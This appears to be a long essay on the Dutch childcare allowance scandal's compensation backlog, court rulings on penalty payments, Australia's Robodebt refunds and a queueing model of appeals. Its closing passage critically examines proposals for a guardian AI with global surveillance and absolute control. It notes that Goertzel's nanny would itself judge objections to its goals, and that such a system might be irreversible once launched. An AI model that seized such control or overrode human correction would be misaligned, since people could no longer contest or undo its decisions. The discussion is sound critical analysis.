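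Van Ettekoven and Besselink disagreed less than their tone suggests. Van Ettekoven conceded that the Division could have read the Childcare Act differently in 2011, and for most parents a different reading would have been enough. If the father in the €296 case had kept his entitlement to about 97% of the allowance, even a strict reading of Article 26 would have required him to repay only the remaining €257. The strict reading mattered mainly for people with no entitlement at all, such as the mother of five whose childminding agency had defrauded her. Besselink's argument is therefore stronger for the ordinary all-or-nothing case.

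According to the Raad van State, most scholars who have written on the question think the Division's old interpretation was wrong, though its strict reading of Article 26 has more support than its reading of the Childcare Act. Some defenders of the old interpretation mainly blame parliament, which passed the acts and could have amended them at any time.

Besselink also accused the Division of deferring to the government. Van Ettekoven had told Trouw that the judges would probably have accepted a more proportionate approach if the tax authority had taken one from the start. If that is right, the law allowed more than one reading and the Division chose the agency's, so parents who appealed to it did not get an independent check on how the agency read the law.

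### The apology

The Division published its reflection report in November 2021, after interviews with parents, lawyers, the agency's representatives and its own judges. In January van Ettekoven had written that the court could have changed course earlier. In the report, the Division concluded that it could and should have done so. It acknowledged that it had denied parents the legal protection they were entitled to count on, and apologised. The Division still considered the strict reading suitable for parents who could account for nothing. In its view, the judges' mistake was to trap themselves in an interpretation that allowed no exception for smaller errors.

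The court was reviewing its own conduct, and Van Ettekoven, who chaired the steering group, had been president of the Division since 2017, when it was still applying the rule. An outside committee followed the work and commented on the drafts, but because judicial deliberations are secret, the reviewers could not disclose in detail what judges had argued in 2014 and 2016. The report is most convincing where it goes against the court's interest, as with the unanswered letter from Rotterdam and the unrecorded settlements.

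The Division did not reopen its closed childcare cases as part of the review, but it did consider parents' requests to revise a ruling. In both October 2019 rulings, it had given the agency 26 weeks to make a new decision and left the agency to determine what to do about everyone whose case had already been decided under the old rule.

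## The backlog in correcting the errors

The rulings of October 2019 helped parents whose cases were still open. Many others had lost, missed a deadline or never objected, and under Dutch law the decisions against them stood. The government therefore set up the recovery operation (*hersteloperatie*), a separate programme run by the allowances agency, now called Dienst Toeslagen, to assess and compensate them. The backlog arose when the agency tried to correct its mistakes, although people often assume it caused the scandal.

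### The stages of the recovery operation

Parents who registered by the end of 2023 first had a quick check of whether the agency had probably wronged them. Those who passed received €30,000. Ministers agreed on this minimum payment so that the agency could pay parents before working out what each had lost.

The full assessment (*integrale beoordeling*) came next. Officials went through the file, heard the parent's account, and decided whether the agency had wronged the parent and how much compensation was due. Parents keep the €30,000 even if the calculated amount is lower or officials conclude that the agency did not harm them (Engwirda, 2025). Parents who disagree with the assessment can lodge an objection and then go to court.

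The calculation covers the allowance that the agency reclaimed, but not how the reclaim affected a parent's life. One family may have repaid €10,000 out of savings, while another with the same debt lost its home. Parents with larger losses can therefore apply for further damages in a third stage. The government first assigned these claims to the Committee for Actual Damages (CWS), which examines each one and advises the agency on what to pay.

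The committee could not keep up. Without intervention, its queue would have taken another ten to twenty years to clear, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July from the state secretary, Sandra Palmen. As an official in 2017, Palmen wrote the internal memo about stopped allowances that the tax authority ignored.

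The government added two faster routes. One goes through a foundation, Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), and the other is MijnHerstel, a digital route that opened around the start of 2026. Both use fixed amounts for particular kinds of loss and aim for a settlement that the parent and the state sign. Parents who want a formal decision can still get one.

Since late September 2026 parents have also been able to ask for an individual calculation. It suits those whose losses exceed the fixed amounts, for example because they lost a business or had high medical costs. They must show how large the loss was and make a plausible case that the childcare debt caused it. Some of the events happened more than fifteen years ago, so parents again have difficulty proving their claims, though less than before.

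### Queues at each stage

As the agency worked through one stage, people began to wait at the next.

| Date | What people were waiting for, or had asked for | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Applications past their legal deadline | 41,335 |
| Early 2025 | Court cases pending over late decisions | 2,845 |
| February 2026 | Objections pending against the full assessment | about 7,400 |
| 1 June 2026 | Applications received for further damages | over 20,000 |
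| August 2026 | Parents awaiting a decision on further damages | about 16,000 |

These counts cover different things, so the fall from 41,335 to 16,000 does not measure progress through a single queue. By February 2026 the agency had finished the full assessment of every parent it recognised as harmed, but each completed assessment could lead to an objection, a claim for further damages or both. Palmen expected about 26,000 applications for further damages in total, or 60% of the 43,000 recognised parents.

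The new routes had settled few cases by the summer of 2026. About 2,300 parents had signed up for MijnHerstel. It had dealt with just over 500 of them, and about 75 had signed a settlement. SGH was handling about 7,250 requests. Parents still in the committee's queue who had not chosen a route would in principle move to MijnHerstel on 1 September. The cabinet still aimed to compensate everyone financially by the end of 2027.

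In December the Administrative Jurisdiction Division published newer figures in the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). In mid-August the agency was working on the applications of 2,770 of the roughly 16,000 parents still waiting, so it had not yet started on more than 13,000.

The backlog arose partly because the government underestimated the job. According to a parliamentary paper in the official Dutch gazette, Officiële bekendmakingen, the number of harmed applicants kept turning out higher than expected, and decisions fell behind at almost every stage. Palmen conceded that the system for assessing damages could not be scaled up to help so many parents on time, and that it had therefore not complied with the law.

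The operation also promised support beyond money, including help with debts and, for some children, turning student loans into gifts. A support team deals with about 1,700 parents in 45 other countries, where creditors do not have to observe the Dutch pause on debt collection. Much of this help is valuable, but it requires staff to arrange it.

### Penalty payments and the first rulings

Under Dutch law, when an authority misses a deadline for a decision, the person waiting can send it a written warning and go to court if it still has not decided two weeks later. If the judge agrees that the decision is late, the judge sets a new deadline and a penalty payment (*dwangsom*) for each day the authority overruns it. In recovery cases the penalty has often been €100 a day up to €15,000, so it stops growing after 150 days.

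Engwirda reports that parents had filed 14,441 appeals over late decisions by August 2024 and that the government had budgeted €157 million for penalties. That is enough to pay the maximum penalty more than 10,000 times.

Judges saw early on that lawsuits over late decisions would not fix the operation. In April 2023 the Midden-Nederland district court gave the agency extra time because it considered the statutory deadlines unrealistic. The judgment, quoted in questions to the government (Tweede Kamer, 2023), describes the procedure as a way to prompt a decision, not to punish the authority or compensate the person waiting. Judges could help the parents who sued, but they could not speed up the operation as a whole.

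The Division took a similar view on 23 August 2023. It considered differing deadlines among district courts undesirable, but held that administrative judges could not solve the agency's problems. In a case note, Van den Bosch and Bruggeman summarise its position as leaving that task to the legislature. That was a defensible reading of a judge's role, but it left thousands of parents with deadlines the agency could not meet.

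The courts continued to set different deadlines and penalties. Rotterdam and Midden-Nederland lengthened the period to 40 weeks and halved the penalty to €50 a day, the Dutch legal news site Advocatie reported. On 26 March 2025 the Division set a common rule for late decisions on objections. The agency gets 60 extra weeks and then owes €100 a day, again up to €15,000. The Division also called it bitter that the operation had become so stuck, according to a letter the state secretary sent that day to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

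A uniform period of 60 weeks treated parents in different districts alike and was closer to what the agency could manage, but it could not increase the number of case handlers.

### The end of effective penalties

On 3 June 2026 the Division went much further. It found that decisions on applications for further damages were "completely stuck", in the words of Rechtspraak's *Jurisprudentienieuwsbrief Bestuursrecht* (2026), the Dutch courts' case-law newsletter. District judges must now give the agency the ordinary two weeks to decide, and for one year they must set the penalty at zero.

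The Division had three reasons. First, the agency had been paying very large sums in penalties without deciding any faster, and it was ignoring court deadlines on a large scale. Second, nobody could tell the judges how long an application normally took, so they could not set a deadline that was neither needlessly long nor unrealistically short. They used the statutory two weeks, although they knew the agency would not meet that deadline. Third, they thought further penalties would make matters worse, because the lawsuits were probably lengthening the wait.

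The Division also found that the faster routes, SGH and MijnHerstel, conflicted with the purpose of the law on the recovery operation. In response, Palmen promised that parents would be able to choose an individual calculation and a formal decision, with independent advice on disputed points. She told parliament that the ruling was a "very painful" finding, according to the record on 1848.nl, a site that monitors Dutch politics.

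On 27 July the Midden-Nederland court refused to follow the Division. In three cases it gave the agency 118 weeks from receipt of the application, the statutory 52 plus 66 more, with a penalty of €50 a day after that. The penalty is capped at €15,000, according to the Rechtspraak newsletter. For an application received on 1 January 2025, the agency would have until early April 2027, and the penalty would stop growing in February 2028.

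The court explained its disagreement in a statement relayed in Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*. It read the statute as giving judges no power to leave out the penalty, without which parents could not enforce a judgment against the state. The court also doubted that a zero penalty would reduce the number of lawsuits, since in its experience parents mostly wanted to know when to expect a decision. It thought a penalty could still work if the agency had a realistic amount of time to avoid it.

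The judges acknowledged that departing from the highest court was unusual. They justified it by citing the Division's own conclusion after the scandal that courts should contradict one another more openly. The Division had not answered Rotterdam's objections to the all-or-nothing rule.

Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported that a second court, in Gelderland, had also decided in August to keep imposing penalties, and that the Midden-Nederland rulings were already under appeal at the Division.

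This time the Division answered, in a ruling of 2 December 2026. It confirmed its June ruling and kept the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027, but agreed with Midden-Nederland that this was hard to reconcile with effective legal protection. It called the arrangement temporary and promised to review it after that date. If the agency can say when it will decide a particular application, a judge may make that date the deadline instead of two weeks. For late decisions on objections, the 60-week period and the penalty of €100 a day remain.

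Midden-Nederland has the better argument about the value of a judgment. A two-week deadline gives a parent very little if everyone expects the agency to miss it and nothing happens when it does. An opinion piece on the Dutch site Joop, *De Raad van State beschermde de overheid. De rechtbank trekt een grens* (2026), complained that the state had benefited from its own failure and quoted Palmen as saying that the end of penalties gave her "some room" to handle cases.

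The Division's case is stronger on the likely effects of penalties. A penalty of €50 a day per application does not enable an agency with more than 13,000 unopened applications to decide them all. The 118 weeks are also partly a guess, because the agency could not supply reliable processing times. But neither court had good evidence on whether penalties had ever worked. The queue persisted despite them, but that does not show how long it would have been without them. District courts had been setting different amounts and deadlines, so comparing how quickly the agency decided cases from each district during that time would have been a fair test.

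### How lawsuits and separate decisions added work

A parent who sues the agency over a late decision can move up the queue. If the agency can decide 100 files a week and courts have ordered it to decide 60 particular ones, only 40 places are left for parents who did not sue. The parliamentary paper in the official gazette describes this as a dilemma, because each lawsuit is understandable but makes other parents wait longer. The longer wait gives those parents a reason to sue as well.

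Each lawsuit over a late decision also takes up staff time, because someone at the agency has to respond to it and track the new deadline, but it settles nothing about the harm. According to the government's answers to questions in early 2025, published by the Tweede Kamer, the district courts had 2,845 cases pending about late decisions, compared with 716 proceedings about the content of decisions. Most of the cases about late decisions concerned objections to the full assessment.

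Winning a case over delay did not always get people a decision. In one case from Rechtbank Gelderland (2024), a man objected in May 2022 to a decision made that month. He sued over the delay that November, and in March 2023 the court gave the agency ten weeks to decide, with a penalty of €100 for each day it was late. In 2024 the court was considering another appeal from him because the objection was still undecided.

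The agency multiplied these cases by splitting up its decisions. A family may need separate decisions for several allowance years and for different forms of compensation. Advocatie reported that some parents brought as many as four appeals over a single objection because it concerned several partial decisions. If all four appeals led to the maximum penalty, the family would receive €60,000, twice the minimum payment. Parents could collect penalties even if the agency had not recognised them as harmed.

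Parents who sued when the agency really was late were using the remedy the law provided, with free legal aid if they qualified. Some people called this abuse, which is a poor description. But the penalties went to the parents who sued most often, who were not necessarily those with the greatest losses.

Disputes about the content of decisions were split up in the same way. In nine rulings on one day in April, a district court warned that most proceedings could deal with only one part of a parent's recovery. Parents could wait years for a first decision and a response to their objection, then spend many more years in the courts. Advocatie reported that the judges considered this the opposite of what the recovery operation was meant to achieve.

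Another ruling of 3 June 2026 shows how the agency could prolong even a case it won. A mother claimed compensation for 2006, 2009 and 2010. The outcome depended partly on whether the agency had actually collected the money it reclaimed for 2009 and 2010, but it produced its collection records only fifteen days before the hearing of her final appeal. If she had seen them at the start, she might not have appealed. The Division agreed that she was not entitled to compensation, but called it incomprehensible that the agency had not checked earlier whether it had collected the money, and ordered it to pay her costs.

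### The cost of speed

The €30,000 payment helped many people quickly, as intended, but their cases stayed open because every recipient could still go through the full assessment and ask for further damages. In a June 2024 debate, Pieter Omtzigt, one of the members of parliament who had exposed the scandal, called the scheme the original mistake. In the Tweede Kamer's *Afhandeling compensatie van aanvullende werkelijke schade in de toeslagenaffaire* (2024), he argues that ministers devised it too hastily and that the worst-affected parents ended up at the back of a very large group.

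He probably has a point. The agency also had to examine around 26,000 registered people whom it did not recognise as harmed. Paying everyone the same sum did not help it identify which families were still in serious trouble. It could have made the payment and then handled those families' cases first.

Speed also raised the risk of paying people whom the agency had not wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. If that is right, they make up nearly half of the recognised parents, and at €30,000 each the state paid them at least €600 million.

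The Dutch benefits agency stopped many childcare allowances, saying that parents had not answered its requests for evidence. When officials assessed these parents' cases years later, they often could not show that the agency had sent the requests, so they assumed it had stopped the allowances without looking at each case. A register of outgoing letters has since suggested that the agency did write to many of these parents.

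According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, which relays NRC's reporting, one family had received more than €690,000 when two of the children sued for more. The Midden-Nederland court found that the tax authority had repeatedly asked the mother for proof between 2007 and 2009. She had not shown that the children went to childcare in 2008 and 2009, for which she had received almost €50,000. The court concluded that the authority had not been biased against her. The children's lawyer thought this reasoning too hasty and expected to appeal.

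The article also says the mother apparently found the demand reasonable, since she repaid the money over eight years and never objected. That inference is unsafe, because many parents with wrongful debts did not object either.

Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She wrote that the register shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether the parent replied or what happened next. A missing reply was also never a separate ground for compensation. Officials looked for five signs of bias, including demands for too many documents and the refusal of an allowance over the slightest irregularity. A parent who received every letter could still have been treated in one of the other biased ways, or have lost a whole year's allowance under the all-or-nothing rule.

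This is a good reason not to treat 20,000 as a count of people who suffered no wrong, but it does not show that the figure is too high. Palmen said that finding the true number would mean repeating every full assessment, including the parents' own accounts. She refused because this would cause great anxiety and further delay, and because the government had promised at the start not to reassess anyone it had recognised.

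Reviewing a sample would be less disruptive. Independent assessors could reopen a few hundred randomly chosen files, with a guarantee that nobody would have to repay anything, and estimate how many parents should not have qualified. They might not settle every file, but a rough range would be more useful than the present dispute. The agency already uses the register in objections, appeals and civil cases, so it regards the register as evidence.

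The group of possible claimants may still grow. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one recognised parent. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the state secretary about the ruling in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). The ruling does not necessarily conflict with the Midden-Nederland court's decision about the other family, because that court had first found that the authority did not wrong the mother.

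### Bulk refunds in Australia

Australia could repay Robodebt in bulk because every averaged debt had the same flaw that the government conceded in Amato's case. The government could search its own files for these debts, cancel what was outstanding and return what it had collected. It announced the refunds in May 2020 and began paying them that July.

The Australian government had to refund about A$751 million and cancel roughly A$1 billion in debts. Recipients did not have to find their old payslips. Some had probably been overpaid at the time and received refunds anyway. Australia thus accepted the same kind of error that troubles the Dutch, but it was easier to defend because the government was returning money it had no legal basis to take.

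A similar approach in the Netherlands would have solved only part of the problem. If the files were complete, the agency could have recalculated every reclaim made under the all-or-nothing rule in proportion to what the parent had paid. But it had also stopped allowances on suspicion of fraud, and correcting those cases required judging what officials had known and done. Above all, the Dutch government promised to compensate people for the consequences of a debt, which a database of debts does not record.

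### What the refunds left out

The Australian refunds covered only the money taken, although people had been without it for months or years and some had borrowed to pay. If the department had since recalculated a debt from payslips, it did not refund the recalculated amount, because that amount was no longer based on averaged income.

The government settled the Robodebt class action on 16 November 2020, the day the trial was due to begin. It agreed to pay a further A$112 million, mainly in place of interest, without admitting liability. Spread over the 381,000 people who had paid, this came to about A$290 each before legal costs. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021.

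At that time, the evidence did not show that senior officials had known averaging was unlawful, and Murphy thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered the legal advice and the efforts to conceal it. The recipients' lawyers went back to court, claiming that officials had knowingly abused their powers, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first settlement.

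The new sum comes to about A$1,100 for each of the 433,000 people whose debts were calculated by income averaging. The government also agreed to pay up to A$60 million to distribute it and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. The settlement took longer than refunding the debts in bulk. Class action settlements need a judge's approval, and Beach considered this one in 2026, more than six years after the department stopped using averaging.

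An average of A$1,100 may be generous to someone who repaid a small debt without much trouble, but it is very little for someone who became seriously ill under the pressure, or for the families who told the Royal Commission that a relative had killed himself after receiving a debt. Compensating them properly would require individual inquiries into cause and loss, like those that have occupied the Dutch committee for years.

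Catherine Holmes, the Royal Commissioner, considered a general compensation scheme and advised against it. She expected assessing claims to be enormously expensive because Robodebt had affected people in such different ways, and she thought the money would do more good as higher welfare payments. The Dutch experience supports her view of the cost. But without a scheme, the people with the worst losses would have to sue for themselves, and they are among the least able to do so.

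## How appeal backlogs grow: a simple model

The Dutch recovery operation built up a backlog because applications came in faster than officials could decide them. The Australian tribunal had no such backlog of averaged debts because so few of them reached it. Simple arithmetic shows how the same appeal system could produce either outcome.

### The formulas

Suppose an agency imposes *D* sanctions a year, and a share *f* of them are wrongful. A share *p* of the wrongly sanctioned people appeal, and so does a share *q* of the rightly sanctioned. The number of appeals in a year is then

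*A* = *D*[*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*]

Reviewers can decide *C* cases a year. If *A* is larger than *C*, the backlog grows by *A* − *C* a year. A case joining the end of the queue waits about backlog ÷ *C* years.

The number of wrongful sanctions that no reviewer sees is *Df*(1 − *p*). This expression doesn't contain *C*, so hiring more reviewers won't reduce that number unless more people appeal because waits are shorter.

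### An invented example

In this model, an agency imposes 1,000,000 sanctions a year, and 20% of them are wrong. Of the people sanctioned correctly, 1% appeal. Reviewers can decide 13,000 cases a year. The table shows the results for three appeal rates among people sanctioned wrongly.

| | *p* = 2.5% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals from wrongly sanctioned people | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
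| Appeals from rightly sanctioned people | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| All appeals | 13,000 | 18,000 | 108,000 |
| Yearly growth of the backlog | 0 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Wait for a case filed after one year | none | nearly 5 months | over 7 years |
| Wrongful sanctions never reviewed | 195,000 | 190,000 | 100,000 |

At a 2.5% appeal rate, the tribunal seems to be exactly the right size, though this column has the most people with a wrongful sanction. If all 200,000 of them appealed, the reviewers would have 208,000 cases a year, 16 times what they can decide. There were always too few reviewers, but the low appeal rate hid the shortage. Press coverage or a clearer letter could lead more people to appeal and reveal the shortage within months. The tribunal would then seem to have got worse, even though only the public's knowledge had changed.

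The backlog in the middle column would stop growing if the government raised capacity to 18,000 cases, but 190,000 wrongful sanctions a year would still go unchallenged. It would also stop growing, with no extra reviewers, if the agency cut its error rate from 20% to 7.5%. About 71,000 wrongful sanctions a year would then go unchallenged.

An agency can also reduce the number of appeals in ways that are harder to judge. According to official answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch recovery operation took measures to limit objections to its full assessments, and the share of assessments that drew an objection fell from 24% to 17%. The fall alone doesn't show whether decisions improved or parents with good grounds to object gave up.

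### Why delay starts before capacity runs out

The table shows no wait when appeals exactly match capacity. This is too optimistic, because the figures are based on appeals arriving at an even pace.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, allows for uneven arrivals. Its simplest model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and handling times that vary widely around an average. The mean wait from filing to decision is the average handling time divided by (1 − load), where the load is *A* ÷ *C*. If a case takes one working day on average, the mean wait is two days at 50% load, five at 80%, ten at 90% and a hundred at 99%.

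The delay arises because a reviewer who is idle on Monday can't use those hours for cases that arrive on Thursday. At half load, the reviewer has plenty of time to catch up after a busy week, but at 99% load only one hour in a hundred is spare, so most of one cluster of cases is still waiting when the next arrives. Variation in handling times adds to the delay. If every case took exactly one day, the average time to a decision at 90% load would be 5.5 days instead of ten.

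A large tribunal has shorter waits than a single reviewer at the same load. With a hundred reviewers sharing one queue, the average wait before someone picks up a case is at most a tenth of the handling time at 90% load, and at most one full handling time at 99%. The hundredfold delay should therefore not be expected at a national tribunal. But this advantage requires that any reviewer can take any case and that people appeal independently of one another. Mass enforcement breaks the second condition, because an agency that sends out 20,000 letters in a week may also cause a wave of appeals.

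After a wave of appeals, the tribunal can use only its spare capacity to clear the backlog. Suppose 1,000 extra appeals reach the tribunal in the example, which can decide 13,000 a year. If it normally runs at 90% load, it has room for 1,300 extra decisions a year and clears the backlog in about nine months. At 99% load, it has room for only 130 and takes nearly eight years.

### How long the Dutch queues would take to clear

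In early 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for the Committee for Actual Damages (CWS), which works out each parent's loss individually. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* gave an official estimate of 15 years to help them all, which implies 600 cases a year. A month earlier, the Ministerie van Financiën had put the committee's capacity at about 900 cases a year, which would clear the queue in ten years. The longer estimate may include cases the committee was already handling, or it may be based on an earlier, slower pace.

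The committee could decide 75 cases a month, but from February 2026 it would have had to decide about 400 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027. As the Ministerie van Financiën reported in March, the committee stopped taking new cases at the end of February, and the government directed the waiting parents to the faster routes, SGH and MijnHerstel.

Much of the pressure then shifted to SGH. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation could not handle the number of incoming files. Four in five parents chose SGH, although MijnHerstel could see them immediately and might make an offer within a month. MijnHerstel's spare capacity did little for parents who preferred SGH.

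SGH was completing about 300 applications a month. According to Hart van Nederland, Palmen said that to get a proposal to every entitled parent by the end of 2027, it needed to complete at least 675 a month. That meant about 10,000 applications in the roughly 15 months remaining. At 300 a month, they would take SGH almost three years, until mid-2029.

Even 300 a month may be too high. The *Leermonitor* (2026), the monthly progress report of Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), counted 2,880 parents who had signed a settlement by 31 July, apparently 178 more than a month earlier. A government letter of October 2025 on 1848.nl said just over 1,300 had been compensated through SGH, so the average since then was about 160 to 175 a month. Either SGH sped up sharply in August, or the 300 includes something other than signed settlements, such as offers. At 178 a month, settling the same 10,000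 applications would take almost five years.

Little's law, another result from queueing theory, can help check such figures. In a steady process, the number of people at a stage equals the number who pass through each month multiplied by the months each person spends there. At the end of July, SGH had 1,729 parents at its registration step. If 300 a month moved on, each would wait about 175 days. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a member of parliament's questions based on a report in Trouw, gives a similar wait of 180 days before SGH takes up a claim. SGH may therefore have been starting about 300 cases a month and settling fewer, in which case the number of unfinished cases was growing.

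The three months that Hart van Nederland reported for an offer from SGH probably cover only part of the process. By the same check, the 4,452 parents who were past registration but still in the process would spend about 15 months there on average, at 300 a month. These estimates are rough because SGH was not in a steady state, but that is unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

A process with several steps can't finish cases faster than its slowest step, so extra staff help only if they work on that step. The largest group of parents at SGH, 2,016 of them, were working with a volunteer to write an account of what had happened to them. SGH had 7,589 certified volunteers, more than the number of parents in the process. Unless many of those volunteers were inactive, recruiting more would probably do little to speed up the process.

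Members of parliament suggested changing the order of cases instead. In Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), a report on an October debate, one member proposes taking relatively simple cases first, and Palmen replies that this is already happening. Suppose an official has one case that takes ten days and ten cases that take a day each. If she starts with the long one, the average parent waits 15 days for a decision. If she leaves it until last, the average falls below seven days. The work takes 20 days either way, so taking simple cases first doesn't finish it sooner, and it makes parents with the most complicated losses wait longest.

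### One ruling for many cases

A ruling with general effect can shorten a queue without anyone deciding the cases in it one by one. Suppose that 90% of the 200,000 wrongful sanctions in the example come from one faulty rule. Deciding those 180,000 cases individually would take the reviewers almost 14 years, even if they did nothing else. If a single ruling obliges the agency to cancel all of those sanctions, the 171,000 people who never appealed get the same result as the 9,000 who did.

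The number of appeals falls too. The remaining 20,000 wrongful sanctions lead to 1,000 appeals, and rightly sanctioned people still bring 8,000. The total of 9,000 is well within the reviewers' capacity. If the first year's backlog of 5,000 is typical of that year's appeals, half of it concerns the faulty rule and disappears at once. The reviewers clear the other half in under eight months.

When a ruling has general effect, the appeal rate matters much less. If only one in a thousand people under the faulty rule appealed, reviewers would still get 180 appeals against it a year. Delay matters more, because the agency keeps applying the rule until the ruling. A test case filed at the end of the first year waits nearly five months, and in that time the agency wrongly sanctions another 69,000 people.

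All this depends on one remedy fitting every case. An agency can cancel everyone's debt in the same way, but compensation for the harm a debt caused has to be worked out person by person. Suppose a claim takes 20 hours, with 18 spent on whether the agency acted wrongly and two on the amount. A ruling that settles the first question for everyone saves 90% of the work. If the agency's conduct takes only two hours and the other 18 go on establishing whether the debt caused an illness or the loss of a house, the same ruling saves 10%. The claims before the CWS were closer to the second kind, because only the parents' further losses were left to assess.

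The Hague court's ruling of November 2026 in favour of three children whose mother was harmed by the scandal had the same limit. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the court considered the family exceptional because the agency had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight allowance years. Other children would have to show that the state was careless towards them too, and which part of their harm the affair caused.

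Governments can shrink the individual part of the work by using fixed amounts and presumptions. The Dutch cabinet did so for parents who had repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years. It decided to presume that the reclaim had caused their later losses if they met any one of three conditions:

- the agency had stopped their allowance while they were still using childcare;
- the agency had taken at least a year to restore their entitlement, even in part;
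- their income was at or below subsistence level.

Other parents in this group must explain why a small debt hit them so hard.

Rules like these are faster because they are less exact, and they suit some people badly. Parents who turn down the fixed amount for an individual calculation can't go back to it, and the ministry expects many of them to end up with less. That risk helps keep the slower queue for individual calculations short by discouraging parents from joining it.

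### Reviewer errors and people who give up

The formulas treat *D*, *f*, *p*, *q* and *C* as fixed and independent, but in practice they affect one another. A long wait, for example, discourages some people from appealing and leads others to sue over the delay. Appeals may also come later than expected. The Dutch ministry found that its repeated changes to the compensation system had led some parents to wait because they thought a better option might become available. The formulas also count every sanction equally, whether the debt is €50 or €24,000.

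The model so far also assumes that everyone who appeals stays in the queue. Suppose instead that a quarter of the people waiting give up each year. With 18,000 appeals and 13,000 decisions a year, the backlog then stops growing at 20,000, when the 5,000 people who drop out each year match the gap between appeals and decisions. The queue would look stable in the tribunal's figures, even though more than a quarter of appellants never got a decision. At SGH, 275 parents had left the process by the end of July 2026, about one for every ten who had signed a settlement. Some of them may have switched to another route.

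Finally, the formulas count a case as dealt with once someone has decided it, even if the decision is wrong. If reviewers mistakenly uphold one in five of the wrongful sanctions they see, the 10,000 justified appeals in the example lead to only 8,000 corrections. Each of the other 2,000 decisions harms one person, but a mistaken ruling with general effect would leave all 180,000 sanctions in place. The Dutch rulings on the all-or-nothing rule had this kind of effect for eight years. Such a ruling might even shorten the queue by discouraging further appeals.

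## What the two cases predict for a guardian AI

A guardian AI would impose restrictions in bulk under a single set of rules, as Centrelink and the Dutch allowances agency each did in one country, but it would do so worldwide. Nobody has built one, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel and Nick Bostrom have described versions of it as a way to survive dangerous technologies. Their versions differ in how they deal with the AI's possible mistakes.

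### Three proposals

The most ambitious proposal is the Sysop Scenario, which the American AI theorist Yudkowsky named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) considers a superintelligent AI that acts as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. A blogger who heard him present the idea around then recalls, in *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), an AI with absolute control that would enforce safety and stop rogue AIs.

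Yudkowsky tries to prevent mistakes through the AI's design. His ideal is an AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that is, and whose philosophy people would trust more than the programmers'. The book also covers layered mistake detection and a hardware "flight recorder", which could help the AI and its programmers find faults in its reasoning. An appeal would add evidence from the person being restricted, who may know something that the AI and its programmers do not. The number of human reviewers would hardly matter if the AI's judgement really were better than any of theirs, but an appeal is supposed to test whether it is.

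Goertzel, an AI researcher, wanted something more limited and temporary. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. Goertzel developed the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The "singularity" is a future burst of extremely rapid change driven by superhuman AI. The nanny would hold back dangerous technology while people worked out how to make that change go well, and would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

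Two of the nanny's built-in goals deal with mistakes. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would be open to suggestions from "intelligent, thoughtful humans" that it was misreading its goals. Neither amounts to a right of appeal, because people under wrongful restrictions could be far too few to form a majority, and the AI would judge for itself whether a suggestion had merit. Goertzel includes no reviewers and does not estimate how many the system would need. He admits that the AI might misinterpret even the goal of being open-minded. He replies only "Oops" to the worry that someone might notice a fatal flaw after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

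The wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggest that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making a fully superintelligent AI safe. If they are right, nobody could build a trustworthy nanny AI quickly as a stopgap.

Bostrom (2019), a philosopher, comes closest to describing an enforcement agency. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he imagines an invention that lets almost anyone destroy a city, and thinks more than one person in a million might use it whatever the punishment. One way to stop them would be a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings as they arrive. The AI sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, staffed day and night, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch an inspector, a police unit or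 a drone. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways people could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that at US$140 per person a year, the world could pay for this system with less than 1% of its GDP. For 8 billion people, that is about US$1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't estimate the number of officers, but if the AI referred one recording per person per year and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the stations would need about 830,000 full-time officers. These officers would decide whether to intervene. AI and human supervisors would watch them for abuse, but Bostrom's sketch includes no way for the wearer to contest the decision afterwards.

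In a note, he suggests that 100 randomly chosen citizens could watch each anonymised recording and pass it to the authorities if at least ten found it suspicious. With 8 billion recordings a year, everyone on Earth would have to watch about 100 a year. The panel would also be sensitive to shared prejudice. If each member has an independent 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the panel refers about 3% of innocent people, but if a common prejudice raises that chance to 10%, it refers 55%.

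### Eight billion restrictions a year

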